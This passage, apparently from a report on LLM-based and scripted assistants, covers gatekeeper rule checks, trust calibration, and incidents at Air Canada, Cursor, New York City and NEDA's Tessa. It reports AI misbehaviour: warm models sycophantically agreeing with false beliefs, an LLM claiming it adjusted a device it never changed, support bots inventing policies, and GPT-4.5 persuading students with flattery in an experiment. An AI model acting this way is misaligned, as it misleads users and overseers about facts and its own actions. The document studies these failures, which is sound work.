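After the checks, the system handled 82% of the commands correctly, which includes doing nothing when no action was possible. It got the other 18%, or 70 commands, wrong even though the gatekeeper had checked every proposed setting. An earlier test, which used typed commands and simpler instructions, suggests why. The most common errors in that test were doing nothing when the home had a suitable device (13% of cases) and choosing a wrong value (5%). The gatekeeper can't add a missing action, and it doesn't block a wrong value that the device accepts.

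The test was fairly easy. The recordings included background noise and a range of speakers, but a laptop played them in a quiet room, 40 centimetres from the microphone. Small lights stood in for the appliances, and nobody lived with the system. Hewitt also used the gatekeeper's rules to determine the correct outcome for each command, so the test couldn't reveal a mistake in the rules. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably make fewer errors.

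### Errors that pass every check

An LLM's proposal can follow every rule and still be wrong. If a traveller asks for the 12th and the LLM proposes the 13th, the proposal passes as long as the date exists, the booking belongs to the traveller and the price is within the limit. Only the traveller can catch the error, when asked to confirm the change. Suppose an LLM misinterprets 80 of 1,000 requests and the rules block 30 of the resulting proposals. The other 50 reach the confirmation screen. If travellers notice four out of five of these errors, the system still makes ten wrong changes.

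Omissions are harder to notice. The program gets the $50 limit only from the LLM. If the LLM leaves it out, the program has nothing to compare the price with and allows a $120 change. The designer can reduce this risk by requiring the LLM to fill in the limit every time, even if it is "none", and by showing the traveller "Price limit: none" next to the price.

An LLM can make a false statement without proposing any action, which leaves the program nothing to check. This happens if a traveller asks whether a second bag is free and the LLM wrongly answers yes. Hewitt rated the explanations that the LLM gave for the 390 commands and found 12 that didn't match the settings it had written. In one, it tried to set the humidity on an air purifier and reported that it had adjusted the humidifier. The gatekeeper examines only the settings, and the explanation goes to the loudspeaker separately, so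 a system built this way could block a change and still announce that it had made it.

Prepared sentences keep the LLM from misstating anything the software can look up, such as a date, a price or the outcome of a change. They don't help much with open questions, such as a general one about baggage. For these, a designer has to choose between an LLM that may be wrong and a system that can answer only the questions somebody has prepared for.

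The rules also need maintenance. Hewitt's gatekeeper needs an entry for every device in every home, and new kinds of task, such as managing a calendar, would need new code. Hewitt considers the design most suitable for small and medium-sized homes. If an airline began allowing name changes and nobody updated the permission rule, the LLM might offer a change that the program then refused. A check against the current list of settings would have caught Gemini's faulty lamp routine, but only if someone had removed colour from the list.

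Strict rules also block requests that a person could easily interpret. For example, the LLM might write "living room lamp" for a device listed as "living room light". Hewitt suggests several remedies, such as accepting similar names, sending the error back to the LLM for another try, or moving a number to the nearest permitted value. The last remedy could be worse than a refusal, because it would turn a request for 95 degrees into 35, the hottest setting available, which nobody asked for.

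### Whether better models will make the rules unnecessary

Some engineers see fixed logic as a temporary support. In the article that Digitpatrox reposted, Anish Kattukaran, Google's head of product for Google Home and Nest, says Google runs two systems in the home. The more tightly constrained one is in charge for now, but Google aims for the more powerful one, Gemini Live, to run everything eventually. Fixed rules tend to produce dead ends, and Rausch's team at Amazon set a goal of "no dead ends", meaning that Alexa+ should always be able to explain itself or suggest another way.

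Recent progress on τ-bench's shop tasks supports this view, since the models worked from a written policy without a separate program to check them. Tran noted that Alexa+ had needed examples in its instructions partly because early models were weaker. Rules that a company writes to make up for a weak model cost money to maintain and may hinder the next model.

Dhruv Jain, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, doubts that LLM assistants will ever match the accuracy of the older technology on simple commands. Riedl expects them to become more reliable but sees a trade-off, because the randomness that helps them tell a good bedtime story also makes them worse at switching on a light. Jain calls the old technology 100% accurate, but that is too generous, since it often misheard people or failed to recognise their wording. Still, people need a light switch to be very reliable. Someone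 who gives ten commands a day to an assistant that is right 99% of the time will see it fail about every ten days.

Hewitt's results offer a little evidence on whether larger models need less checking. The gatekeeper blocked something in 30 commands with the smaller model and in 35 with a model twice its size. The larger model also tried to act more often, so the rates were similar, at about 10% and 11% of the commands on which each model proposed a change. Both models are small and old, so these results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

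The argument is strongest for rules that compensate for a model's misunderstandings. A model that always interpreted "No, the 12th" correctly wouldn't need a flow to keep track of the date. But airlines and banks apply identity and permission checks even to capable human staff, because a caller may be lying and because the company must be able to show later who approved a change. A better model might be harder to fool, but it would still have to check the login record to find out whether the person asking to move the flight is the one who booked it.

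## How human-like conversation affects trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its accuracy warrants. A traveller who reads "You're all set for the 13th!" from an airline's assistant can accept the message or take a minute to check the booking. Checking is worthwhile if the assistant is often wrong or if a mistake would ruin the trip. Too much trust can send a traveller to the airport on the wrong day, and too little can lead to half an hour on the phone arranging a change that the system has already made.

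The match has to hold for each kind of request as well as on average. Suppose an assistant answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. A user who follows a random 80% of its answers and does the opposite for the rest will be right with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

which is worse than following every answer. Users do better only if they can tell when the assistant is likely to be wrong, for example by relying on it for flight times but checking what it says about refunds.

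### Liking, trusting and relying

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that research on how people work with machines treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do. Liking a system is separate from both. Someone can enjoy an assistant's jokes, rate its trustworthiness low in a survey and still follow its advice.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied how a program's manner affects people's opinions of it. They instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show different levels of warmth and competence to 58 people, and different levels of two kinds of empathy to another 57. Each person had 18 exchanges with it, on biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated it on 7-point scales. The table shows how much ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of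 each trait:

| Trait | Human-likeness | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Competence | no clear effect | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Recognising the user's feelings | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | 0.5 | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Warmth made the program seem more human, but competence had nearly four times as much effect on trust. This is only partly reassuring, because participants rated how capable the program seemed and didn't have to act on its answers. The study therefore can't show whether a warm manner makes people check the answers less.

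### The ELIZA effect

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because of what it writes. Weizenbaum noted in 1966 that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. The secretary wanted privacy with ELIZA despite knowing it was a program, so the effect doesn't depend on mistaking the program for a person.

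Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass of Stanford University argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply social rules to computers out of habit. In one experiment, people worked with a computer tutor and then rated its performance. Those who rated it on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different computer or paper, as if out of politeness. The participants were used to computers and denied that they would ever be polite to one. If the same habit applies to customer service, a bot that asks customers to rate it at the end of a chat will get inflated ratings.

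People don't treat computers entirely as they treat each other. *Like Having a Really Bad PA* (Luger and Sellen, 2016) cites a 2003 experiment by Shechtman and Horowitz that varied whether people believed they were talking to a human or a computer. Those who thought they were talking to a human put more effort into the conversation and said more about the relationship.

Treating a program socially does little harm while it only chats. The risk arises when people give it a role, such as adviser or assistant, and expect it to do what a person in that role could do. *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives* (2026) lists this expectation among the risks that researchers associate with human-like LLMs.

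### What Siri's jokes suggested

Luger and Sellen's study shows how such expectations arise. In late 2014 and early 2015 they interviewed 14 regular users of Siri, Google Now and Microsoft's Cortana. All but one had begun by playing with the assistant, often by looking for jokes its designers had hidden in it. One user, Denise, said Siri "nailed the jokes", although she had trouble making it recognise her words.

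Siri's jokes got people to try it, and some went on to use it for reminders and calendars. But Luger and Sellen concluded that the jokes also made Siri seem cleverer than it was. A designer had written each joke in advance, so a good joke was no evidence that Siri could handle a new request. Users with little technical knowledge expected the most from the assistant, and they were also more likely to call it "he" or "she" and to blame themselves when it failed.

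Google Now had much less personality. Its users described it as a tool, never called it "he" or "she", and had a more accurate idea of what it could do. This fits the theory that a human-like manner inflates expectations, but 14 interviews can't establish it. People had chosen their own assistants, and Google Now was mainly a voice-operated search engine, so its abilities would be easy to judge whatever its manner.

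These assistants are now outdated. An LLM may write both the joke and the tool call, so its fluent replies are somewhat better evidence of ability than Siri's stored jokes were, but they are still unreliable evidence, as Pogue found with Alexa+.

### Warmer models make more mistakes

A warm manner can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote LLMs' replies from real conversations with people to sound friendlier while keeping the content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

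The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the test. The warm versions made more errors on all four tests, with the largest increase, 8.6 percentage points, in medicine. The gap also depended on what else the user said:

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 points |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
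| A question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A question and a false belief about the answer | 11 points |
| A question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this from human writing, in which friendly people often avoid contradicting each other. If a traveller who has just lost a parent writes "at least I can change my flight for free", a warm model may be more likely to agree, both because the traveller is grieving and because they have stated a belief.

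The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with replies in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, so it is unlikely that the extra training itself did the damage. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but allowing for length reduced the average gap only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Most of the warm models did as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

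All five models are outdated. The training also rewarded only a friendly style, whereas a commercial developer can reward accuracy too and might avoid much of the loss of accuracy. Still, warmth raised trust a little in Kadambi and colleagues' study and lowered accuracy in this study. Together, these effects would make trust less well calibrated, which is a problem for anyone who adds warmth to win trust.

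### Following an assistant that is always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance directly. Students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for a particular answer and was allowed to say false things. On the first four questions, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

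In one experiment, 128 students received no information about whether the assistant had been right. On the fifth question, 90% of them adopted its answer if it had a perfect record, and 89% did so if it had been wrong every time. They relied on both versions about equally even though they rated the unreliable one as wrong slightly more often (4.0 versus 3.0 on a 7-point scale).

The fifth question in that experiment was one the student had been unsure about. A larger experiment, with 420 students, used a question that the student had answered correctly and with an average confidence of 95%. It also replaced the conversation, for about half the students, with a single line stating which answer was correct. Some students learned the true answer after each question and others did not. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer for the assistant's wrong one:

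| | Assistant previously right | Assistant previously wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Feedback allowed students to calibrate their trust. Without it, an assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Conversation was much more persuasive than the hint, at 42% against 17% overall. But the conversation also gave reasons, which the hint did not, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of sounding human. A written explanation with no chance to reply would have been a better comparison. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, which suggests that the social side of the conversation played some part.

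GPT-4.5 is outdated, and ordinary assistants aren't instructed to mislead, so the results are a better guide to what people do when an assistant is confidently wrong than to how often that happens. Looking up travel rules resembles the condition without feedback, because a traveller who accepts a wrong answer about baggage may not find out for weeks.

People may also become less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes experiments in which people answered six questions about films, some with access to an LLM, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions about small visual details, such as the colour of the team's shirts in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because the model was likely to invent an answer. Chiara Marcoccia, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro ran five experiments with a total of 3,132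 people, according to PCWPlus.hu's *A téves AI-tanácsoktól háromszor pontatlanabbak lettek az emberek*. With AI advice, participants were right a third as often and more than twice as confident.

### Sales calls and angry customers

The best-known field experiment on disclosure, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), predates LLM assistants. It randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a bot or a human worker. The calls followed a tight script, so the bot resembled a task-oriented dialogue system more than a chatbot. The bot sold as much as experienced staff, and about four times as much as inexperienced staff, when it didn't reveal that it was a machine. Disclosing this at the start of the call cut sales by about 80%. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot found it less knowledgeable and empathetic, although its script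 was otherwise the same.

The experiment shows that disclosure reduced purchases, but not whether either group's trust in the bot was well calibrated. A customer who declines a financial product from a stranger on the telephone may be making a good decision, so the fall in sales does not establish that the bot lost trust it deserved.

Attitudes may also have shifted since 2019. In another experiment by Jones and colleagues, people accepted advice from LLMs 83% of the time and from human advisers 65% of the time. But the LLMs and the humans wrote different arguments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of labelling an adviser as AI or human.

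*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) examined how angry customers respond to human-like chatbots, using chats from an international telecoms company and four experiments with more and less human-like bots. Angry customers were less satisfied with the human-like bots, thought worse of the company and were less inclined to buy from it again. Customers who weren't angry did not react this way. The researchers suggest that a name and a personal manner lead people to expect more help, and that angry customers react badly when they don't get it. Siri's users were disappointed in a similar way, but this study had more participants and controlled conditions. Its bots predate LLM assistants, which can solve more of the problems that made customers angry.

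### After an error

An August 2026 study led by Sayyed Khawar Abbas of Corvinus University of Budapest looked at how people react to wrong advice from AI shopping assistants. The journalist Nordqvist (2026) describes the study in *How inaccurate AI shopping advice can weaken customer trust*. The researchers first interviewed 25 people who had received incorrect AI output while shopping online. They then gave 590 people in 15 European countries a short story in which an assistant recommended a product, either accurately or with invented information.

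Readers of the inaccurate version scored 4.48 on a measure of violated expectations, compared with 2.18 for readers of the accurate version. Those who felt let down were more sceptical, thought the assistant less competent and trusted it less. Those who trusted it less, in turn, had weaker intentions to use it again or buy the product. The participants were volunteers imagining a purchase, so it is unknown how many real shoppers would leave.

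The effect of an error on trust depends heavily on whether the user discovers it. Rejón-Guardia, Molinillo and Anaya-Sánchez (2026), in *AI hallucinations in tourism*, found that people's intention to follow travel advice fell further when an error had bad consequences. A frame-based system may therefore lose more trust by saying "Sorry, I didn't get that" than an LLM loses by inventing a baggage rule, at least until the customer learns at check-in that the rule is false.

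The consultancy Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers of businesses in February and March. Only 27% were prepared to give a chatbot a second chance once it had let them down. If people acted on this, even a fairly good system would lose users quickly. Suppose a bot fails one request in ten and 73% of customers leave after a failure. The chance that a customer is still using it after ten requests is

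(1 − 0.1 × 0.73)¹⁰ ≈ 0.47

More than half would have given up on a system that is right nine times out of ten.

People's actual behaviour is harder to judge from the survey. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot if the company had offered one, only 7% had used a chatbot or digital assistant in their latest contact with customer service. Gartner attributes the difference partly to past disappointments, but many companies may not have offered a chatbot. A general dislike of talking to machines can't be the main reason, because customers were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool as the company's own bot. Gartner uses "chatbot" in the everyday sense, covering both designs, and the figures don't show which design disappointed people.

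An earlier survey, Gartner (2023), found much the same. Of 497 customers, 8% had used a chatbot in their latest service contact, and a quarter of those said they would use it again. That quarter is about ten of 40 people, so it is a very rough estimate.

### When plain systems lose trust they deserve

Users in Luger and Sellen's study abandoned whole kinds of task after a few failures, usually between two and six. Allan reasonably stopped asking Siri to book cinema tickets after several failed attempts. But some users cut back to reminders and weather forecasts, or nearly stopped using the assistant, without finding out what else worked. Two enthusiasts who had tested Siri's abilities used it for more complicated requests and forgave its mistakes more readily.

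Careful behaviour can also look like incompetence. When a system's confidence in a date is below its threshold, it should ask again, but the traveller hears the same question twice and concludes that the system isn't listening. It helps to reword the question to explain why the system is asking again, as in "I heard the 12th, but the line is bad. Is that right?"

Some friendliness therefore seems worthwhile. Kadambi and colleagues found that raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54 points, but raising it from medium to maximal added only about 0.06, which could be chance. A system that is civil and acknowledges what the user has said may get nearly all the benefit without endearments.

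In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), participants could adjust an agent's personality. Many felt more connected to it when it was respectful and warm. Some preferred a rougher style that reminded them of their friends, but others found that style irritating.

In some uses, much of a chatbot's value comes from its conversational manner. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports that people who had talked to LLMs about their mental health often called the conversations "personalized" or "nonjudgmental". A program that seems not to judge may help people express what they would hide from another person. That comfort can also lead them to disclose more than is wise, since a company may store the conversation.

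### Disclosure, limits, confirmation and apologies

Telling people that they are talking to a machine respects their right to know, and European Union law now generally requires it. But it does little to help them judge how much to trust the machine, because good and bad systems carry the same label. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program. Nordqvist reports that showing some participants in the shopping study a notice about the system didn't significantly reduce the effect of a wrong answer on their expectations.

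General warnings have the same weakness. In their first two experiments, Jones and colleagues told students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically. Most still followed its advice. There was no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have helped somewhat, but it clearly wasn't enough.

Chatbots help users more when they state specific limits. Half of Luger and Sellen's users said they didn't know what their assistant could do. A traveller who reads "I can change dates but not names" knows when to rely on the system and when to ask for a person. Gartner likewise advises companies to start with the kinds of problem a bot resolves reliably and to say clearly what those are. Crolic and colleagues' explanation also implies that modest claims at the start should leave angry customers less disappointed.

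Visible confirmation is probably the most useful remedy for tasks, because it provides the feedback that Jones and colleagues found necessary. Luger and Sellen's users accepted a spoken confirmation for an ordinary alarm, but wanted to see an important message on the screen before sending it. When booking software itself displays a changed date, the traveller can check the result without having to judge how sincere the assistant sounds.

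There is no equivalent for most advice. An assistant can cite its sources, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* reviews earlier work in which access to sources helped people spot wrong answers. It also notes that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer poorly, presumably because many readers don't open them. Expressions of doubt can also change how much people rely on an answer, but they improve calibration only if the assistant shows more doubt when it is more likely to be wrong.

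When something goes wrong, people want it fixed more than they want an apology. The shoppers Abbas and colleagues interviewed generally found apologies and broad explanations less useful than changes that would prevent another false answer. Alexa+'s apology to Pogue for a wrong tune was worse than useless because another wrong tune followed.

When a service bot fails, the remedy is often to transfer the customer to a person. In Gartner's survey, customers unwilling to deal with AI most often said that the option of switching to a human agent might change their minds. The switch works best if the bot passes on the information it has already collected. A bot that says "I couldn't change your flight, and your booking is still for the 14th. I'm connecting you to an agent, who can see your request" admits the failure, prevents a wasted trip to the airport and saves the traveller from explaining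 everything again.

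## Consequences in customer service, banking and health

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was booking a trip from Vancouver to Toronto after the death of their grandmother. The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly said that travellers could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and claimed in time, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after the trip.

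### The Air Canada ruling

The dispute went to a small-claims body in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. The reasoning had four steps:

1. The airline was selling Moffatt a service, so it had a duty to take reasonable care that its statements were accurate.
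2. The chatbot's statement was wrong, and Air Canada did not show that it had taken such care.
3. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement. The chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct policy, but a customer has no reason to assume that one part of a website is more accurate than another.
4. Relying on the statement cost Moffatt the difference between the full fare and the bereavement fare.

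Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The decision does not bind other courts, but lawyers cite it widely because few similar cases have reached a judgment.

The public record doesn't show what kind of program Air Canada's bot was, although people often describe the case as an LLM hallucination. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the bot worked. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that it is unclear whether the bot used artificial intelligence at all. Moffatt's conversation also took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the bot may well have picked a prepared reply that someone at the airline had written wrongly or failed to update.

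If the reply was prewritten, the error was in the stored text, and the bot would have given the same wrong answer to everyone who asked the same question. An LLM working from the correct policy page might have done better. If a model generated the reply, a prewritten one would have avoided the error, provided that its writer had the policy right. In either case, somebody at the airline needed to check the bot's answers against the fare rules.

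### Invented rules at Cursor and in New York

The cause of the error is clearer in the case of Cursor, a code editor with built-in LLMs. In April 2025, a fault began logging some users out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and was told in an email from "Sam" that a subscription covered only one device. Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system, though the email didn't disclose this. Users posted the reply on Reddit, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologised and blamed "a front-line AI support bot".

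The bot had to explain a fault it knew nothing about. Many software companies limit the number of devices, so a one-device rule was a plausible explanation, just as an airline's model might invent free changes "within 48 hours". A task-oriented system with intents for passwords, billing and cancellations would probably have failed to recognise the complaint and passed it to staff. The user would have waited longer but avoided a false answer. The bot's human name, Sam, made the error worse because readers could reasonably think an employee had written the email. Cursor now labels AI replies to support emails.

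New York City's business chatbot gave wrong answers on subjects that its sources covered. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using Microsoft's AI services and information from more than 2,000 official web pages. In March 2024, the news site The Markup reported that the bot had told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in the city.

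Here the chatbot generated wrong answers, and nothing checked them against the law before users read them. A city lawyer could have written correct answers to all three questions in an afternoon, and a program that selected prepared answers would have given them every time. But business owners ask about thousands of rules, and such a program could not have answered most of their questions. The Markup showed that the answers were wrong but did not identify any business that had acted on them, so the actual harm is unknown.

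Mayor Eric Adams kept the bot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 the next mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said the city would shut it down, calling it "functionally unusable" and putting its cost at around half a million dollars.

### Bank customers in loops

Banks have had more trouble with programs that could do too little. *Chatbots in Consumer Finance*, a June 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), estimated that 37% of the US population had used a bank's chatbot in 2022 and found that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. The report used "chatbot" in its everyday sense. Many of the programs it covered were designed as simple task-oriented systems that followed decision trees or looked for keywords, though some newer ones used LLMs.

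The bureau had received complaints from customers who could not get a straight answer or reach a person. It described "doom loops", in which a bot keeps returning the same unhelpful text. In such a loop, NLU doesn't recognise the request, and the dialogue policy has no rule for handing the customer over to staff.

Misunderstanding a customer can cause more serious problems than annoyance. A customer who writes "I never bought this" may be disputing a charge, which federal law requires the bank to investigate within set time limits. If the program classifies the message as a question about recent purchases, the bank may unknowingly fail to meet this duty. Delays can also lead to late fees.

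An LLM would be more likely to recognise the dispute but might not resolve it, since LLMs have failed most of τ-Knowledge's bank tasks in published tests. A much cheaper remedy is to add a rule to the older design that transfers the customer after two failures. This would end most loops, as long as the bank employs enough people to answer. Assistants such as Fargo, which use an LLM only to identify the intent and slots, address the recognition problem but still need that rule.

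Companies may overlook the problem because they measure "containment", the share of conversations that never reach a paid employee. *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026) criticises this measure. Suppose that out of 1,000 conversations, the bot solves the problem in 550, the customer gives up in 250 and staff take over in 200. Containment is 80%, although the bot solved only 55% of the problems. Removing the transfer button would raise containment further.

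In a 2023 Gartner survey that Brinsa also cites, chatbot users resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. A cancellation fits easily into a frame, while a dispute often requires someone to weigh evidence and approve a refund. The survey took place before most companies had LLM bots, so its figures describe the older design better than the newer one.

The CFPB's chatbot report was research, and it created no new duties and gave customers no right to speak to a person. In August 2024, the bureau announced plans for rules against bots that waste customers' time, but it had not proposed any when the administration changed in January 2025. In May 2025, the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. The chatbot report was not among them, and the laws on disputed charges that it discussed still apply. The report therefore remains useful as evidence of what went wrong.

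### Tessa before and after its upgrade

Tessa was a scripted program that taught a course on body image to people at risk of an eating disorder. In 2022, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues published a randomised trial of Tessa with 700 women. After three months, women who used Tessa had slightly fewer concerns about weight and shape than women on a waiting list, a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

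In March 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, told its telephone helpline staff that it would close the service. It planned to keep offering Tessa, a chatbot. At the end of May, the activist Sharon Maxwell, who has had an eating disorder, published advice that Tessa had given. It recommended losing one to two pounds a week, eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than the body uses, and weighing oneself regularly. NEDA took the chatbot offline almost at once.

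Cass, the company that ran Tessa, told the broadcaster NPR that it had added generative AI to the program's question-answering in a 2022 upgrade. NEDA said it had not known about the change. The researchers had written a script with no weight-loss advice, so the original program could not have given Maxwell these answers. The new reply generator failed by giving common diet advice to people for whom dieting is dangerous. Nobody has documented an injury, but Maxwell said such advice would have made her own illness worse.

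The script had faults too. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), William Chan and colleagues describe how the earlier Tessa sometimes praised users at the wrong moment. When one user listed things they hated about themselves, Tessa encouraged them to keep recognising their great qualities, because the script's author had expected a positive answer. An LLM would almost certainly have detected that the answer was negative. A hybrid could have avoided both errors by using a model to interpret the user's message and a script to supply the reply. Even a crude check that blocked calorie targets would have caught some of what Maxwell saw.

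### Scripted and generative therapy

Woebot, an app that taught techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, used only prepared replies. Its writers and clinicians planned the conversations, and a language-understanding component selected which branch of the conversation to follow. About 1.5 million people had used Woebot before the company closed it on 30 June 2025.

Alison Darcy, Woebot's founder, told the health news site STAT that the app closed mainly because getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was costly and difficult. The closure did not follow a harmful reply. LLMs had also made the scripted app look dated, and the FDA had not settled how to regulate a therapy app that used them. Using an LLM would therefore not have saved Woebot as a medical product. General-purpose assistants avoid this problem because their developers do not sell them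 as treatment, though people use them for emotional support. A person had reviewed every sentence Woebot sent, and some of its users probably moved to a program with far fewer controls.

The strongest trial result for a generative therapy program comes from Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College built by training LLMs on therapy conversations written by experts. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025) assigned 106 adults to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. The participants had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating-disorder concerns.

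The table compares this trial with the main ones for Woebot and Tessa. The effect is the difference between the two groups, in standard deviations:

| Program | Replies | Participants | Comparison group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | scripted | 70 students | an electronic book on depression | 0.44 on depression, after two weeks |
| Tessa (2022) | scripted | 700 women at high risk | waiting list | 0.20 on weight and shape concerns, after three months |
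| Therabot (2025) | generative | 210 adults | waiting list | 0.85 on depression, after four weeks |

Therabot's effect is the largest, but the trials do not show that generated replies work better than scripted ones. Tessa's participants did not yet have an eating disorder, so they had less room to improve. People on a waiting list receive nothing, so comparing a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show how much of the benefit came from attention or the expectation of help. Woebot's researchers compared the two approaches more directly by having 160 people use either the scripted app or a generative version for two weeks. Users were about equally satisfied with both, and neither caused serious harm, but the trial was too small and too short to detect rare dangers.

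Staff also read Therabot's messages after it had sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an unsuitable reply, such as medical advice. These numbers are small for a trial in which the average participant used the program for about six hours, but a company with a million users could expect many such replies and would need a large staff to catch them. The trial supports generative therapy under supervision, but it provides little evidence of how safe the therapy would be without supervision.

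### The Oxford trial of medical advice

Medical knowledge is also of limited use if the conversation doesn't bring out the right facts. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

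| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full description | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using an LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People given an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were about 1.8 times as high.

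Information got lost in both directions. Participants often left out important symptoms, and the models did not reliably prompt for them. When a model did mention a relevant condition, the participant often left it out of the final answer, perhaps because the model had also suggested others. The models could also be inconsistent. Two people used very similar words to describe a sudden, severe headache with signs of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

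A frame could have prevented part of this, because a program with required slots for when the pain began, how severe it was and whether the neck felt stiff would have asked everyone the same questions. Symptom checkers have worked like this for years, with mixed results. Hannah Semigran and colleagues (2015) entered 45 standard cases into 23 of them. The programs listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of cases and gave suitable advice on the level of care in 57%. The 57% is close to the LLMs' 56.3%, but the cases were different, and trained researchers rather than patients typed in the answers.

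A better design would probably combine an LLM that interprets a patient's own words with a fixed list of warning signs that it must ask about. The Oxford participants were imagining an illness, and people in real pain might describe it more fully or less clearly. All three models are outdated, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. But GPT-4o and its contemporaries could already name a relevant condition nearly every time, so more knowledge alone would not have closed the gap.

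### Duties to disclose the machine

Lawmakers have responded to complaints that chatbots pass for people and that they fail to help. Disclosure rules address the first complaint. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and given no later than the first interaction. Providers are exempt where a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the system is AI, and some police uses are also exempt. For a large company, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

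The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and its introductory text excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. ELIZA would therefore probably not need a label, even though it fooled some users.

American disclosure rules come mainly from the states. California prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Maine requires businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI chatbot that they might otherwise take for a person, and Utah requires disclosure when a consumer clearly asks. California also has a law on companion chatbots, which people use for social contact. Counsel Stack's *California § 22602* (2025) says the operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must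 also send a reminder every three hours, according to the privacy organisation EPIC, and users can sue over violations.

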